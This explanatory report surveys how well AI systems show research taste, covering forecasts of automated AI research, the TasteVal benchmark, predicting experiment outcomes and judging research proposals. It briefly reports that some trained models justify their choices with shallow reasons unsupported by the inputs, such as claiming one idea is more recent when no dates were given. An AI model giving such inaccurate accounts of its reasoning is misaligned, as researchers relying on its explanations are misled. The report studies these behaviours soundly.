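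Lifland and colleagues estimated that, if METR is right, AI has sped up Anthropic's progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 percent. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

One method extrapolates research taste with a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes AI will keep improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, and estimates when AI's taste will match that of the best human researchers. This gave July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty about the settings was handled. Another method kept only the full model's simulations that matched METR's estimate of the speedup. Their median arrival date was earlier, February 2027, partly because AI in these simulations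 usually already had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and partly because the full model includes further acceleration. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helped them gave a later date, mid-2028.

How soon AI could match a top researcher's taste depends heavily on how fast its taste improves. Going from a median researcher's taste of 1 to a top researcher's 3.7 takes about 1.9 doublings. If AI reached the median in September 2026 and its taste doubled every three months, as it has on TasteVal since December 2025, it would reach the top level in about six months, around March 2027. If its taste doubled every 14 months, as it did on TasteVal before December 2025, it would take until late 2028. These rough estimates don't account for the possibility that AI is better at experiments on a set problem than at choosing problems.

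Lifland and colleagues had no direct measurement of taste inside Anthropic, so they inferred it from the speed of overall progress. But progress on the ECI can speed up for other reasons.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

One possible reason for the faster progress is that researchers had more chips for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a large part of the explanation, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips for experiments as they become more productive. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli estimated that doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gave researchers no extra help. Tadepalli expects that faster growth in experimental compute mattered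 about as much as AI's help to researchers. If so, what looks like improving AI taste may partly result from running more experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the largest reports of AI's usefulness. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees reported that the latest AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that if AI made every researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91 percent of its experimental computing power than its best AI models. OpenAI researchers answered a question about a similar trade, and the median researcher would give up only 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this corresponds to working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. But the answer leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, which was already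 a capable model.

METR itself was less skeptical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR had seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from speeding up further. This doesn't contradict Tadepalli, because a company whose chip supply is growing quickly might not notice that it depends on that growth.

Erdil has much longer AI timelines than the AI Futures Project. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduces a November 27 discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that within a year AI will be able to win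 any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Erdil's earlier work offers a reason to expect a long wait. In 2024, he worked on a study of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite it among studies suggesting that past software progress wouldn't have kept accelerating without some other source of growth. In other words, *β* is high compared with the rate at which better software improves research. But the studies mostly describe research by humans, and the question now is how much the researchers themselves improve as software gets better.

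The other reason, argued in Erdil's essay with Barnett, is that a researcher's whole job takes a very wide range of abilities. If that is right, research cannot be fully automated until AI has acquired the last of them. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, a company needs only coding skill and research taste to automate its software research.

### Whether these models make taste necessary

In the AI Futures Model, research effort never falls to zero as long as taste is above zero, so in the model, enough experiments can make up for poor taste. For example, suppose AI's taste stops improving, coding labor is unlimited, and experimental compute triples every year, which is about how fast Cunningham and colleagues think it has been growing. Research effort scales with compute to the power of 0.65, so it doubles each year. If *β* is 1, software efficiency eventually doubles each year too. Progress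 continues, but more slowly than the threefold yearly improvement that Cunningham and colleagues use for recent years.

Under these assumptions, a company whose AIs have half as much taste as a rival's still improves at the same rate, but its software is half as efficient at any given time, which puts it about a year behind. A smaller *β* makes progress faster and widens the software gap between the two companies, but the gap still takes about a year to close. So according to the equations, poor taste delays a company but doesn't prevent it from automating research. If its supply of chips stops growing, the delay is much longer. With *β* equal to 1 and constant taste, each doubling of software efficiency then takes twice as long as the last.

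The equations can't show whether this is realistic, because they assume that running twice as many experiments can make up for having half the taste. That may be reasonable for adjusting a training recipe, where even a careless search sometimes finds an improvement. It is much less plausible for a problem that a researcher with poor taste would never think to work on. Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of taste as one reason human labor might remain a bottleneck, but their estimate doesn't include it.

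Neither model requires AI to have good judgment outside research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones affect whether research sustains its own acceleration. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future and would show up in fields such as software and mathematics, where results are easy to check. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if AI researchers found a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples.

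The AI Futures Model predicts when AI will become better than human experts at almost everything, but its builders describe the step from research ability to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings are not evidence about this step because they concern only AI research.

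## How well AI systems choose experiments on a set problem

Researchers can measure experimental taste more directly than Lifland and colleagues did by giving people and models the same problem and the same chips and comparing their results. They can also have a model predict how an experiment will turn out before anyone runs it. Both methods need a score that a computer can check, so they work best on the part of taste that is easiest to verify.

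### How TasteVal compares models with experts

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks for TasteVal, spending about 30 hours on each. The tasks include choosing text for training a language model, training one from scratch, fine-tuning an existing one, predicting which answers people prefer and making a model resist hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions during training. The nine-language project is a sample that they left out of the benchmark. They chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above what experts reach, so that the benchmark can measure how much better than experts a model is.

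The person or model under test acts as the Researcher and only describes experiments, while Claude Opus 4.8 is always the Coder. Because everyone gets the same Coder, a model can't score well just by being a better programmer. The Researcher can spread its 40 hours of computing over 120 hours, which leaves plenty of time to think between experiments. After each experiment, it sees its score on a validation set. The final result comes from a separate test set whose scores it never sees, so changes that happen to suit only the validation data don't improve that result.

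Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, then worked with the same budget and Coder as the models. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, so the baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert.

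Suppose the best expert finishes a task with a certain score after 40 hours, and a model first passes that score after 20. The model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so by this measure it has twice the expert's experimental taste. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 2 on one task and 0.5 on another average out to 1.

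This works well only for models close to human level. A model that never beats the expert's first submission gets the same low multiplier however bad it is, and a model that ends far above the expert gets no credit for the margin. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as reference points. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in age, then multiply the ratios between references to express the result relative to human experts. The multipliers for the oldest and newest models thus depend on these comparisons between models as well as on how the experts did.

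### Fast progress in efficiency, slower progress in final scores

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026, giving each model six attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The multipliers were 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.07 for OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 and 0.03 for GPT-4. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was presumably pay.

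The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend since December 2025, a doubling every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

Final scores have improved much more slowly. On a scale where 0 is a deliberately naive solution and 1 is the best expert's result, the best models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no statistically significant change in that rate.

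The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows as a project goes on. Suppose an expert's score is 0.95 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model whose score is always 5 percent higher would reach 1 after around 20 hours, so its multiplier would be 2 even though its final score was only 1.05. Near the expert's level, a small advantage in score therefore saves a lot of computing. The multiplier is more relevant to a company that wants a particular improvement with the least computing, while the slower trend in final scores is more relevant to one that wants the best result from a fixed budget.

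Newer models also make better use of their whole time budget. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the 30th hour in 21 percent of its attempts, while Fable 5.1 did so in 43 percent. Older models such as o1 often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether models did worse because the work was split between two AIs. When Opus 4.8 acted as both Researcher and Coder, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with a separate Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random improvements on the validation data.

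### Where the models fell short

To see how original the experiments were, Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. A "tuned" submission follows a known recipe with adjusted settings, a "composed" one combines published techniques, a "modified" one changes the structure of a technique, and an "invented" one includes something new to the literature. None of the 540 was invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, including experiments that failed.

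The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72 percent were composed, 20 percent tuned and 8 percent modified. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect the tasks as much as the models, since 40 hours on one chip is little time to develop a new idea and combining known ones is often good enough. Most submissions with a multiplier of at least 0.5 were composed.

The models depended more clearly on having a good score to aim for. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, the validation data and the validation scores, so the model knew its work would be scored but not how. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts worked with the scores visible, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people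 working under the same restrictions.

In nearly every attempt, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. The newer model, Opus 5.0, was noticeably better at deciding what to measure when nobody had supplied a score, which is a large part of real research.

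Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway. The experts usually tested one change at a time. A model can apparently beat the experts overall despite being worse at judging significance, a skill that a supervisor would teach a new student.

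### Whether the multiplier measures taste

It's debatable whether doing well on TasteVal amounts to having taste. A model could earn a high multiplier by knowing every published recipe and tuning it patiently, which many researchers would call knowledge and diligence rather than taste. *TastyBench*, a December 2025 proposal for measuring taste in language models, defines taste as the intuition and judgment that guide open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. On TasteVal, the validation score is a fairly obvious way to tell which of two solutions is better.

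The same proposal also describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, which is very close to what Jaffe and Sherburn measure. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, say TasteVal's result shows that AI's ability to direct its own research doubles every three months. That overstates the result, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose every problem and wrote every scoring rule themselves.

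Whether this skill is called research taste hardly matters for estimating how many chips a company saves. An AI that reaches the same result in half the time is equally useful whether it relies on intuition or patient tuning. The name matters more for the claim that research taste brings wider judgment. If the multiplier mostly reflects knowledge of training recipes, a high multiplier is weak evidence of how well the same AI would advise a government.

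### Predicting results before running anything

A side experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn suggests how models might save computing. The Researcher normally sat idle while an experiment ran, but in this variant Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though this could be chance (95 percent interval 0.86 to 2.18), and the total cost rose by 53 percent. While waiting, the model often made a numerical prediction of the next result and wrote down in advance what would make it cancel a run.

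Accurate predictions let a researcher skip experiments whose results are already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The model read a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt, then predicted the next score. They measured each error relative to how much the scores in that attempt usually changed from one experiment to the next. Always predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. They repeated some experiments and found that random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible.

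Models have closed about half of that gap. On the current trend they would close 90 percent of it around October 2030, so their predictions are improving much more gradually than their multipliers. Better prediction alone therefore probably doesn't explain the sudden acceleration since December 2025.

An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could predict which of two methods would win on more benchmarks, rather than predict exact scores. The pairs came from conference papers that had tested the methods against each other, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for finding relevant older papers and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method too recent for GPT-4.1 to have seen. The trained system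 was right 77 percent of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52 percent of the time, and stronger reasoning models such as o3 did little better, even with the same search tool.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing, who worked on 45 of the pairs in groups of five. The majority view was right on 22 pairs (48.9 percent) and the trained system on 29 (64.4 percent), but these are too few pairs to tell how large the real difference is. The best expert on each topic was right 60 percent of the time, though Wen and colleagues identified those experts afterward from the same answers. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than a researcher would spend before starting a project. The trained system was also right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished projects, which it could not have read about.

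Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a small model can learn this too. They built 11,488 pairs from a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on most of them. Its accuracy rose from at most 25 percent to 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without special training.

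Both studies counted an answer as right only if the model picked the better idea whichever of the two was shown first. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent, while one with consistent preferences unrelated to the ideas' quality would score 50. Wen and colleagues described 52 percent as no better than guessing, but a model with some insight could get the same score if its answers often depended on the order.

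The 77.1 percent score also partly reflects familiarity, because Mule and colleagues took their main test pairs from the same rankings and years as the training pairs. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained model lost its advantage over the much larger GPT-5, scoring 45.7 percent to GPT-5's 46.0. Some of what it had learned was still useful elsewhere. Its best version scored 67.5 percent on pairs from Wen and colleagues' test, though this was well below the score of Wen and colleagues' own trained system.

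Mule and colleagues also tried to get the model to explain its choices by rewarding it for correct answers and for including its reasoning. One version stopped reasoning, and when they penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another gave shallow reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. These versions still predicted well. A company could therefore end up with an AI that picks good experiments but can't give researchers useful reasons for them.

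### How much past experiments help

A company's researchers usually have to choose among changes to their own training recipe, which published comparisons may not cover. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gathered records of 2,653 such experiments, which had used 171,862 H100 hours. The records come from nine settings, each with a fixed starting recipe, a computing budget and a score. They then had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each new change would improve the score, with and without access to earlier records from the same setting.

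The table shows how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real order, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same records to a simple statistical method that predicts from the most similar past changes.

| Setting | Claude without records | Statistical method with records | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small language model | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
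| Training a diffusion language model, which fills in words in any order | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Teaching a small model mathematics from a larger one | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Making a model answer faster | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On average, the records raised the match from 0.51 to 0.77. Under the bell curve assumptions used earlier for choosing one of 100 untested ideas, a judge with a match of 0.51 does about as well as someone who runs six or seven random ideas, and a judge with a match of 0.77 does as well as someone who runs about 26.

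Records from other models also helped. When Wang and colleagues predicted results for one of five small language models from records of the other four, the average match rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The statistical method did much worse, at 0.36, and one case shows why. The records showed that variants of Muon, the training method from the NanoGPT speedrun, usually helped, so the statistical method predicted a gain from trying one on a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat's recipe already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Without any records, Claude correctly predicted that the variant would hurt, and almost exactly by how much. This is a small-scale example of the skill Ruthenis attributed to senior researchers, knowing how a change fits with the rest of a recipe.

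Better predictions led to better choices. In one test, Claude picked three of 16 candidate changes to run. Records from the same setting reduced the gap in gain between its best pick and the best candidate by an average of 58 percent, and records from other settings reduced it by 52 percent. In a longer test, Claude chose 24 experiments over eight rounds. Its best result was 15.8 percent better with records from the same setting than with no records, and 11.6 percent better with records from other settings.

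Having records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the worst model with records beat the best model without them. Giving Claude much more time to reason raised its match only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records with little reasoning raised it to 0.89. At least on these problems, much of experimental taste seems to be experience that someone can write down and pass on.

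None of this work tests whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. The models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch had at most 190 million parameters, and the tests across settings compared models of similar size.

### Choosing among the AI's own ideas

In all of these prediction tests, the candidates came from someone else or from earlier attempts. In *RTASTE* (Kanke 2026), six models proposed their own. Each model read a recent paper on language processing and its code, then proposed five small experiments that would fit into 45 minutes on one chip. It set a passing threshold for each experiment, estimated the chance of meeting it, and ranked the five from most to least worthwhile. Each model did this for seven papers, both alone and as a team of copies, and other AIs ran all 415 experiments. Running the low-ranked ones is unusual and useful, because a company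 that runs only its top choices can't find out whether it rejected a better experiment.

The forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower score is better. The models scored 0.192, while always predicting the pass rate seen on the other papers scored 0.240. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after reading only the paper and short descriptions of the experiments, so reading code and searching the literature hadn't measurably improved the first copy's forecasts.

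The models' rankings were less impressive. Three AI auditors rated the results, and a model's top-ranked experiment was also the auditors' top choice 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But the rankings beat simply picking the experiment the model had written first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Models tended to write down the obvious experiments first and to rank experiments in roughly the order they had written them.

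The experiments also stayed close to the papers. About two thirds built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5 percent started a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument. The auditors and other AI judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper and were ideas few researchers would have had.

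The larger models were better at designing experiments that answered the question. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna proposed sound experiments as often as its larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but Luna's experiments produced clear evidence 38 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for Sol's. A researcher would need to run about two of Luna's experiments to learn as much as from one of Sol's, so Luna has about half of Sol's taste, in much the same sense as on TasteVal.

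Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, and AIs made all the judgments. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test, and all three saw each experiment's results before judging its value. The models may have ranked the experiments less carefully because every experiment would run whatever its rank, than they would have if the rankings had decided how to spend a budget.

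Even so, in Wang and colleagues' study Claude chose far better than chance among changes to a training recipe, even without records, while Kanke's models hardly improved on the order in which they had written their ideas. One likely reason is that changes to a training recipe can be compared by score to find the best one. People can still disagree about whether a small experiment was worth running after they see the results, which makes choosing small experiments more like problem selection.

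### Learning taste from tens of thousands of results

Wang and colleagues only gave Claude past results to read, but a company could also train a model on them. Greenblatt suggested this in reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, which argues that AI's taste might improve itself faster and faster. It claims that the very best researchers have perhaps ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, although their brains and experience are almost the same. If such small differences matter so much, taste should be able to improve well beyond that of the best humans. With enough taste, a researcher could work out the next design from existing experiments without running any more.

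Greenblatt thought giving AI very good taste might be tricky, but not that hard. The AI would practice predicting the results of experiments, then use its predictions to choose which ones to run. In the nine-language project, an AI that was almost certain a stricter filter would hurt Zulu could skip that run and use the time to test a change whose effect it couldn't predict.

People can't practice this way at scale. A researcher who does two experiments a week would need about 200 years to see 20,000 results. Greenblatt wrote that for an AI, predicting tens of thousands of results provides "relatively clean outcomes based feedback," because each prediction can be checked against the result without anyone having to judge it. The experiments in Wang and colleagues' collection used about 65 chip-hours each. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 20,000 experiments of that size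 would cost about $3.2 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that, and it would already have many such results from its ordinary work. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both got gains from several thousand examples, which suggests that the training would work, at least for problems similar to those in the records.

When a problem has a reliable score and experiments are small, the choice of experiments is fairly easy to verify, which weakens the premise that research taste is judgment about work that is hard to verify. A company can train that part of taste much as it trains coding, so an AI might acquire it without learning to judge anything that lacks a score.

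The premise holds up better for other parts of experimental taste. No company can collect 20,000 results from full-size training runs, so a model would have far fewer examples from which to learn which small-scale results hold at large scale. An AI also doesn't learn from past scores what to measure when nobody has supplied a score. Hiding the score on TasteVal roughly halved the models' multipliers.

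Training on judgments that are hard to verify may not help as much. *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic, scores models on whether they agree with experts about research proposals. One of its creators distinguishes taste in easily verified research from taste in research that is hard to verify, and is unsure how well improving on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others. They think models would already be much stronger if improvements carried over easily.

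## How well AI systems choose which problems to work on

A company can let an AI practice on 20,000 experiments that each have a clear result, but it can't do the same for choosing problems. To find out whether the AI chose well, the company would have to finish the chosen project, which might take a year, and then finish the projects the AI turned down, because a choice is good only if the alternatives were worse. Nobody does this, so anyone measuring how well AI chooses problems needs another standard for judging its choices.

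Researchers have used three indirect measures of how well AI systems choose problems. Some ask experts which of two proposals is better. Others check which of two papers attracted more citations. Others have AI write proposals from older literature, then see whether the field went on to publish anything similar. Expert opinions take only minutes to collect, but experts often disagree, and when they agree they may be making the same mistake. Citation counts depend on fashionable topics and famous authors as well as good choices, and a project that nobody finished has no citations. A comparison with published work gives no credit for good ideas that nobody tried.

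### Agreement with safety researchers

*TASTE* relies on expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 questions, such as why a defense that does well in testing keeps failing against new attacks in real use. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

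Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from a different pair had the same preference only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion between partners raised agreement to 68 percent when the first researcher felt strongly confident, but didn't help at lower levels of confidence. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't help either, so the conversations probably did more than cancel out random errors.

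The benchmark's creators recorded the conversations and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23 percent of them, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21 percent, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. Another 17 percent came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9 percent from one of them not knowing about earlier work. A short conversation that clears up a misreading may still leave researchers disagreeing about what matters.

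The creators then kept only the clearest comparisons, in which one strongly confident researcher had scored two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same winner 77 percent of the time. The *TASTE* summary reports 83 percent agreement on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

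The table shows how often some of the 19 models picked the winner. The last two columns cover the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

| | All 92 pairs | Different questions | Same question | Same question, hidden from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% | 33% | 44% |
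| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |

Only Fable 5 did better than chance, and the margin was narrow. The 19 models averaged 52 percent. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so the order of the models means little. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56 percent, ahead of the much more capable Opus 5.

Some of the errors come from the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and by about 4 points for Fable 5. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though the benchmark averages over both orders.

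Models also gave too much weight to how well proposals answered the question, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed to judge each proposal on its merits instead. When both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations relied mainly on this criterion, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points.

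Choosing between proposals that address different questions is closer to problem selection. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on these pairs, not far below the researchers' 76 percent. If its failures on the other pairs come mainly from a habit of following the prompt, better training might remove them. But only Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on the different-question pairs, and the other 17 models scored between 44 and 60 percent.

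The creators also had five models rate which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings correlated fairly well with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with their own. So the models could often tell which proposal was more novel, and researchers tended to prefer that one, but the models gave novelty little weight when choosing.

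In the discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the creators agreed that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. Another commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that the models used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, scoring 48 percent on its lowest setting and 60 percent on its highest. The labels also depend heavily on one person, who supplied 38 of the 92. *Ideation Arena* (2026) has expert preferences on more than 6,000 pairs of research ideas, so chance affects its results much less.

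*TASTE* also describes a more realistic test. In December 2025, researchers had AI write 40 proposals, chose the best two themselves, and entered them among the human proposals for an Anthropic research fellowship without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. Producing one average proposal is respectable, but the result partly reflects the taste of the people who chose it from the 40.

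### Predicting which papers people will cite

Citations are much easier to collect than expert opinions, and they reflect what many researchers did with a paper over several years. *TastyBench* used them to score models on 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read the core ideas of two papers at a time and picked the better one, and each model's choices produced a ranking. All three were bad at predicting which papers would gain citations fastest. Even when Gemini read each paper's full introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking. The test included no human researchers for comparison, and its creators suspected that citations were a flawed measure.

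Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much better results. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date but with clearly different numbers of citations, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above the 81.6 percent GPT-5.4 scored without this training. As in the tests by Mule and colleagues, an answer counted only if the model gave it with the two papers shown in both orders.

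How the two studies paired papers probably explains much of the difference between their results. The papers in *TastyBench* came from one narrow area and all had at least 20 citations, so models had to rank successful papers against each other. Telling a successful paper from an ordinary one is easier. That skill is still useful, because a company gains a lot by avoiding mediocre projects, but the best researchers stand out by choosing well among ideas that all look good.

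Some of what the model learned applied more widely. Tong and colleagues tested it on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and it scored 83.1 percent. It also predicted which submissions to the ICLR conference got higher review scores with 88.5 percent accuracy, up from 76.8 percent before training. When they trained a version only on computer science papers, its accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in computer science, 6.5 in physics and 3.4 in mathematics. Training also helped on pairs of papers linked to the same professor, so the model wasn't just recognizing work from famous laboratories.

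But researchers write abstracts after the work is done, and an abstract usually describes what they found, while someone choosing a problem has only the question. A model can score well on this test by recognizing a strong result without knowing which questions would lead to one. A paper's citations may also depend on how well it fits current fashions, which matter less to a company that only wants its models to improve.

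Tong and colleagues used their trained judge to teach another model to propose follow-ups to existing papers, a task closer to problem selection. Three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, and to those of leading models 54.2 percent of the time. Nobody ran experiments on the ideas, so the result depends entirely on the language models' judgments.

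Similar training may work in fields without scored experiments. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes training models on records of where social scientists published past work. Leading models without this training were close to chance at judging papers and tended to give middling or favorable verdicts.

### Matching what researchers went on to do

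*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) shows why language models' judgments are a risky guide to choosing research problems. An older model, Llama 3.3, wrote 100 research ideas after searching papers published before June 2023, and another 100 without searching. Jiang compared all 200 with 27,589 papers published over the following 30 months. An idea scored zero if no later paper was similar enough. Otherwise, it got the score of its most successful match, based on that paper's citations and whether a leading conference had accepted it.

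The ideas based on a search averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119. Another language model rated the same ideas out of 10 and gave the two sets almost the same average, 7.44 and 7.40. Among the ideas based on a search, those it rated more novel were less likely to match successful papers (correlation −0.29). It gave 8 out of 10 to a vague plan for a game-theory framework that matched nothing. Training an AI on ratings like these could teach it to write proposals that sound impressive but don't lead to successful research.

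Jiang acknowledges that the method favors conformity. Even an original or sound idea scores zero if nobody else had it or got round to pursuing it. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. This overlap probably doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of ideas, since the same model wrote both.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They gave six language models the literature on four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with human papers from January to August 2026. Since even human papers seldom share an idea, they used how well the 2026 papers matched each other as the human baseline. The AI proposals reached about 26 percent of that baseline in the literature they cited and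 18 percent in their ideas.

In automated research, for example, 19.1 percent of the human papers addressed the same problem as at least one of the other papers most similar to them, and 4.5 percent took the same approach. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 300 proposals on assigned topics, 3.4 percent of the human papers matched a proposal on the problem and 0.4 percent on the approach. Zhong and colleagues conclude that models find the right general directions but not the concrete approaches that people choose. They base the claim about directions on the finding that models with an assigned direction covered most of the tasks and methods that people worked on. But DeepSeek was far below the human level on specific problems as well as on approaches.

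Writing more proposals didn't solve this. Zhong and colleagues increased the number from 300 to as many as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, but matches rose only a little before leveling off. Low-effort trial and error depends on producing many candidates, and here the extra candidates rarely covered a new problem that people thought worth working on.

Some of the gap has nothing to do with taste. A paper from August 2026 could build on work published that January, while the models could search only papers published by the end of 2025. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have seen some of that year's papers in training, but this doesn't seem to have helped, since they reached about 14 percent of the human level on ideas, compared with 26 percent for the two older models. The six also included none of the strongest models available. Matching people's choices was also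 a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest ratings, while DeepSeek matched far fewer and received the highest.

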